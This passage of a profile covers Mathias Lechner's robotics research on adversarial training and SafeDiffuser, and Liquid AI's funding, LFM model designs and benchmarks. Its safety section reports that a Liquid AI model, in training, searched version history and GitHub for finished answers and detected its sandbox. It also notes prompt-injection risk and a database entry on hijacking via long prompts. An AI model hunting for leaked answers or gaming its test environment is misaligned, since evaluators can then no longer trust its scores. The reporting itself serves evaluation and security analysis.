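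The failures under the two milder versions were conditional errors, which happened only when the robot was moving forward, close to the situations that the rule covers. The paper also contains a theorem that such training tends to push errors outside the protected regions, but the robot tests are stronger evidence, because much of the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumption that the network can't fit all the data well.

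For his thesis, Lechner added a driving task. The networks learned from recordings of a human driver in summer and winter, and then drove in a simulator in four conditions, two of which were new to them. Attack strength 0 means normal training. A selection of the crashes per 100 drives follows:

| Network | Attack strength in training | Summer | Winter | Autumn (new) | Night (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
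| Convolutional, 440,000 parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 78 |
| | 4 | 2 | 12 | 61 | 93 |
| | 8 | 12 | 51 | 85 | 87 |
| Convolutional, 7.7 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67 | 87 |
| | 8 | 19 | 20 | 86 | 94 |
| Vision transformer, 2 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| | 1 | 0 | 2 | 43 | 69 |
| | 4 | 0 | 4 | 74 | 81 |
| | 8 | 4 | 5 | 78 | 64 |

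The most striking result is in the autumn column, where training the smallest network against the weakest attack, which was invisible to people, raised crashes from 1 to 30. The network still drove perfectly in summer and winter, so a developer who tested only in those familiar seasons would have missed the damage. Night driving was poor even after normal training.

Lechner concludes in the thesis that adversarial training is a net loss for robots. The evidence supports him for ordinary operation. But nobody attacked the cars in the simulator, so the crash counts measure how much the training worsens driving without measuring how much it protects against attacks. Whether that protection justifies the worse driving depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do. For example, the normally trained laser network drove every route correctly, but an altered scan could make it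 choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away.

In the follow-up paper, Lechner and colleagues checked whether newer techniques had changed the result. They tested 456 models and found that larger networks, vision transformers and better training methods all helped in some cases, but judged that the loss of accuracy still outweighed these improvements by an order of magnitude. In the laser task, no network with a safety guarantee reached 80% accuracy, the level they considered necessary for the real robot.

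Their best gesture result is hard to reconcile with such a strong conclusion. The most accurate normally trained model classified 94.1% of new images correctly but only 0.8% of validation images under attack. A vision transformer with 304 million parameters, trained against attacks on both its images and its weights, scored 88.9% on new images and 89.7% under attack. That seems a reasonable trade if attacks are a real concern, though the second figure comes from one method of attack and does not prove the model is robust. They acknowledge the trend and suggest that combining several techniques may eventually close the gap.

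ISTA's list of Lechner's publications includes a related 2024 paper, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*. "Overparametrization" means giving a network more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Although the 19-neuron result supported using very small controllers, Lechner also found that camera-based control can benefit from large ones.

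### SafeDiffuser

*SafeDiffuser* instead pursues safety by correcting the trained network's plans, without changing the network itself. Xiao, Wang and colleagues presented the first version in 2023, without Lechner. Hasani and Lechner had joined as authors by the time the work appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, according to the reference list of *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026).

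The method applies to diffusion planners, which work like AI image generators. They start with a path made of random noise and clean it up over many steps until it leads to the goal. Nothing in this process prevents the finished path from going through a wall. SafeDiffuser describes each safety rule with a function b that is positive or zero where a point is safe and negative where it is not. After every cleaning step, a small optimisation program finds the change closest to the one the planner wanted that also satisfies

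(db/dx) u + α(b) ≥ 0

where u is the speed at which the point moves during cleaning, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Suppose a point must stay at x = 1 or above, so b = x − 1, and α(b) = 2b. At x = 1.5, the condition allows any velocity of −1 or higher. If the planner proposes −3, the program changes it to −1. At x = 1.1 the limit is −0.2, so the point slows down as it approaches the boundary. At x = 0.5, which is unsafe, the velocity must be at least +1, so the point moves back towards safety. This recovery matters because the initial noise usually puts many points in forbidden places.

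Applying the rule from the first step can trap a point against an obstacle before the path has taken shape. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer two gentler variants. The first lets points break the rule early on but gradually removes this freedom, and the second starts with a loose boundary and tightens it. They prove that the finished path obeys the rules in all three versions, with a probability of almost 1 for the basic version and the first variant.

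The researchers tested SafeDiffuser on mazes, a simulated walking robot and a robot arm. In the maze, the ordinary planner produced a path through a forbidden area, while SafeDiffuser avoided that area. A simpler method that only steers the planner towards safe paths did not guarantee safety and disrupted the planning.

The proof covers the points of the plan but not the movement between them, for which Xiao and colleagues suggest a second safety controller on the robot. Someone also has to write each rule as a formula beforehand, which is easy for a wall whose position is known but much harder for a pedestrian whom the robot must recognise in a camera image.

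## Liquid AI, 2023 to December 2026

Lechner, Hasani, Amini and Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 as a spin-off from CSAIL. The paper on the closed-form network had come out in November 2022, and *Quanta Magazine* ran an article about Hasani and Lechner in early 2023. Hasani recalls on The Cognitive Revolution that investors then filled his inbox with offers. Liquid AI lists Hasani as chief executive, Lechner as chief technology officer and Amini as chief scientific officer. Lechner still held his post in November 2026. Rus, who directs CSAIL, has no executive title at the company.

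The company worked in secret until 6 December 2023, when Liquid AI (2023) announced $37.6 million in seed capital. The investment firms OSS Capital and PagsGroup led the round, with smaller investments from Samsung Next, Shopify's co-founder Tobias Lütke and others. Latham & Watkins (2023), the company's law firm, put the valuation at $303 million. In December 2024 Liquid AI (2024) announced a $250 million Series A round, with the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD as strategic lead. According to SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD to build a new type* (2024), earlier seed funding totalled $46.6 million, which probably includes a further seed investment of about $9 million. Lechner names AMD, Shopify, Samsung and the Abu Dhabi company G42 as the leading Series A investors and gives a valuation of $2.3 billion, more than seven times the seed valuation.

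Liquid AI seems not to have raised another funding round after the one in 2024. Its *News and Updates* lists none between late June and mid-November 2026, and in October *Liquid AI*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, still listed only the 2024 round.

### Why the liquid neurons did not scale

Early in the podcast, Hasani repeats that the closed-form solution makes billions of neurons possible. But when the host, Nathan Labenz, asks how far the approach has scaled, Hasani says hundreds of thousands of neurons, or perhaps one to ten million.

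He explains that the closed form removed the solver, but the network still had to work in sequence. A liquid neuron's response depends on its own state, which depends on everything it received before. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 1,000 tokens, a liquid network has to take 1,000 steps, finishing each before it starts the next. A transformer can process all 1,000 at once during training, which makes training on trillions of tokens affordable.

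Hasani also argues that "scaling laws define architecture". In his view, larger networks benefit less from built-in structure, so plain matrix multiplication works best in the very largest models and special designs help mainly in smaller ones. This fits the company's decision to concentrate on models for phones, laptops and cars. The company also no longer commits to one kind of network in advance.

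### Choosing a design on real devices

The first Liquid Foundation Models (LFMs) appeared in 2024, and Liquid AI released the second generation, LFM2, on 10 July 2025 (Liquid AI, 2025). The *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025) gives the fullest account of their design. It lists 33 contributors alphabetically, including all four founders, and gives Lechner's address for correspondence. This suggests that he had a leading role, although the alphabetical list doesn't show who did what.

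The company chose the design with a "hardware-in-the-loop" search:

1. Engineers supply a set of building blocks. For LFM2 these included attention, several kinds of convolution and two liquid designs: the closed-form network and Liquid-S4, which adds input-dependent behaviour to a faster type of recurrent network called a state-space model.
2. The search combines blocks into candidate models and runs them on real devices, using the software that will run the finished product. It measures the wait for the first token, the time for each further token and the peak memory use. Candidates that exceed the limits drop out.
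3. Engineers train candidates on a reference dataset and score them on more than 50 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills.
4. The search keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on quality, speed and memory and better on one of them.

Suppose three designs use the same memory. A scores 60 and takes 20 milliseconds per token, B scores 58 and takes 15, and C scores 57 and takes 18. C drops out because B scores higher and is faster, while A and B stay.

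STAR, an earlier academic version, judged a model's quality by how well it predicted text and its efficiency by the size of its stored context. These measures did not reliably predict test scores or speed on a device. Liquid AI reports that measuring test scores and device speed directly mattered much more than the choice of search algorithm.

The search repeatedly chose a simple mixture of "gated short convolutions" and a few attention layers. Adding state-space or similar blocks did not improve overall quality within the same limits and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. The search therefore rejected the company's own liquid designs. Liquid AI gives no scores for the rejected designs, so outsiders can't tell how close they came. The result applies to running a model for one user at a time on a phone or laptop processor, and the company does not claim that the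 design is best for large servers.

Lechner writes on his web page that LFM2 outperforms similar-sized models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 in both speed and performance. The technical report's measurements on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone support the claim about speed, but Google's Gemma 3 is a stronger rival. The table shows tokens per second:

| Task | LFM2-1.2B | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
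|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 1,000-token prompt | 335 | 377 | 229 | 140 |
| Reading a 4,000-token prompt | 222 | 295 | 130 | 98 |
| Writing after 1,000 tokens | 69.8 | 67.5 | 54.6 | 39.7 |
| Writing after 4,000 tokens | 55.5 | 67.1 | 37.8 | 26.9 |

Gemma reads faster at both lengths and writes faster after the longer prompt.

### How liquid the models are

A gated short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. For every token, the layer starts with a list of numbers h and computes three new lists from it: a signal s and two gates, B and C. It then calculates

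y = B ⊙ s, z = Conv(y), output = Linear(C ⊙ z)

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, Conv takes a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens, and Linear is a learned matrix multiplication. Suppose one entry of the signal is 2, 1 and 4 for three successive tokens, and the first gate is 1, 0 and 0.5. The gated values are 2, 0 and 2, so the middle token has no effect. With convolution weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the sum is 1.5. If the second gate is 2 for the current token, the result before the final multiplication is 3.

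In global attention, each token compares itself with all earlier tokens and collects information from the most relevant ones. Sliding-window attention does the same over only the most recent tokens, 256 of them in LFM3, which keeps its cost down in long texts. The mixture has changed from one generation to the next:

| Model | Gated short convolutions | Sliding-window attention | Global attention |
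|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 13 | 5 | 6 |

Each convolution in LFM3 covers seven tokens, up from three in LFM2. Thirteen of them in a row reach back only 13 × 6 = 78 tokens, so the model depends on attention for anything older.

None of these layers contains a differential equation. A liquid neuron's state carries over from one input to the next, and the input changes how quickly that state fades. A convolution's gate changes how strongly a token counts, but the layer's memory has a fixed length. Because the gates depend only on the layer's inputs and not on its earlier outputs, a computer can process a whole prompt in parallel.

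Hasani said in 2026 that the gate carried over from liquid networks, because it makes the calculation depend on the input. He points out that Liquid-S4 brought input dependence to state-space models about a year and a half before Mamba, which popularized the idea. The LFM2 report also says that liquid networks inspired the way its models adapt to context. The connection is real but loose, and "liquid" now describes the models' origins better than how they work. Gates are common outside liquid research, and the same report describes several gated convolution designs by other groups.

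Liquid AI's architecture has also become more like a transformer. SiliconANGLE described it as "fundamentally different" from transformers when the company raised its Series A, but 11 of LFM3-1.7B's 24 layers now use attention, the central mechanism of a transformer.

### From LFM2.5 to LFM3

Liquid AI introduced LFM2.5 on 5 January 2026. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), published on 13 October, describes the largest and last model of that generation. The model has 24 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token, because a small router inside the network picks four of 64 specialised parts in most layers. This reduces computing time but not storage, since the device must still hold all the parts.

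LFM3 followed on 27 October with six models of around 2 billion parameters for text, images, audio and decisions. For this generation, Liquid AI expanded the search from one phone and one laptop to 14 combinations of devices and software, including a Raspberry Pi. It tried replacing some convolutions with other blocks, and sliding-window attention gave the best balance of quality and speed.

LFM3-1.7B appears very capable for its size, based on the company's benchmarks. Its average score is 49.4, against 31.6 for the older and larger LFM2.5-2.6B and 47.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than five times as many parameters. LFM3 scores higher than Qwen on browser and office tasks, but lower on fixing software bugs (43% against 51% on SWE-bench Verified) and on difficult science questions (63% against 80% on GPQA Diamond).

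Hasani says that Shopify runs Liquid AI's models in search and recommendations, and according to the company's news list, they reached production Mercedes cars in November 2026. Hasani also reports over a million downloads a week. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence has conditions. Commercial use of the company's open decision models is free only below $10 million in annual revenue, according to Yang (2026) in *Liquid AI 发布 Open d1 系列*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

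### Safety claims and reported failures

In its 2023 launch announcement, Liquid AI promised a framework that "leads to causality, interpretability, and efficiency". The company still describes the founders' mission as building systems that are "capable, efficient, highly aligned, and trustworthy". The early case for interpretability came from networks with 19 neurons, few enough for a person to plot the activity of each one. Nobody can inspect a model with 1.7 billion parameters that way, and the company does not seem to have shown that its language models are easier to interpret than anyone else's.

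Liquid AI's published work is more convincing on reliability. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) addresses a fault, especially common in small reasoning models, in which a model repeats the same passage until it runs out of space. When a model is stuck on a hard problem, it falls back on common words such as "Wait" or "So", and each repetition makes the next more likely.

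To remedy this, the engineers first collect answers in which a passage repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. They find the token that begins the first repeat and take up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. They then train the model to prefer those alternatives at that point. They limit how often any one word appears among the rejected tokens, because suppressing "Wait" everywhere would damage useful reasoning. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B.

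LFM3 also guesses much less than its predecessor. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the published scores imply that LFM3-1.7B answers about 7 of 100 questions correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines the other 86, while LFM2.5-2.6B gets about 9 right and 42 wrong.

Liquid AI has reported that while training LFM2.5-24B-A2B on specialised tasks, its engineers caught the model looking for finished answers in a project's version history and on sites such as GitHub. The model also detected that it was in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Liquid AI suggests that similar patterns in the training data might explain this. It tightened the sandboxes and ran the tests for its published scores in sealed ones. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped looking for shortcuts.

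Security matters more as these models become agents. Liquid AI promotes LFM3-1.7B for sorting email and researching topics on the web, where a stranger can hide instructions in a message or page, an attack called prompt injection. The benchmark table for the text model has no category for safety or security. An outside test of an older model, LFM2-24B-A2B, gives some reason for concern. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the model resisted only 82 of 256 attempts to hijack it with long prompts into outputting the attacker's text. The entry includes no other models, so it doesn't show whether LFM2 is worse than its rivals, and the result may not apply to LFM3.

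Decision models could help here. They read an input once and return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. Yang lists guardrails for agents among their recommended uses. An injected instruction can't make such a model give an answer that isn't permitted, though it might still push the model towards the wrong one. The version in Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026), released on 16 November, can also extract values from documents, and returns "not found" if an invoice doesn't show the amount requested.

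Restricting the answers guarantees the form of the output but not its correctness. Liquid AI does not appear to formally guarantee safe behaviour for any of its published models, and current methods could hardly provide such a guarantee. The transformers in the 2025 verification contest were far smaller than Liquid AI's, and nobody has precisely defined a safe answer to every possible prompt. Quantizing a model to fit on a phone can also change its robustness, as Lechner found during his doctorate.

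Lechner's own public statements as an executive appear to concern only efficiency and performance, with nothing on AI risk, regulation or open weights.
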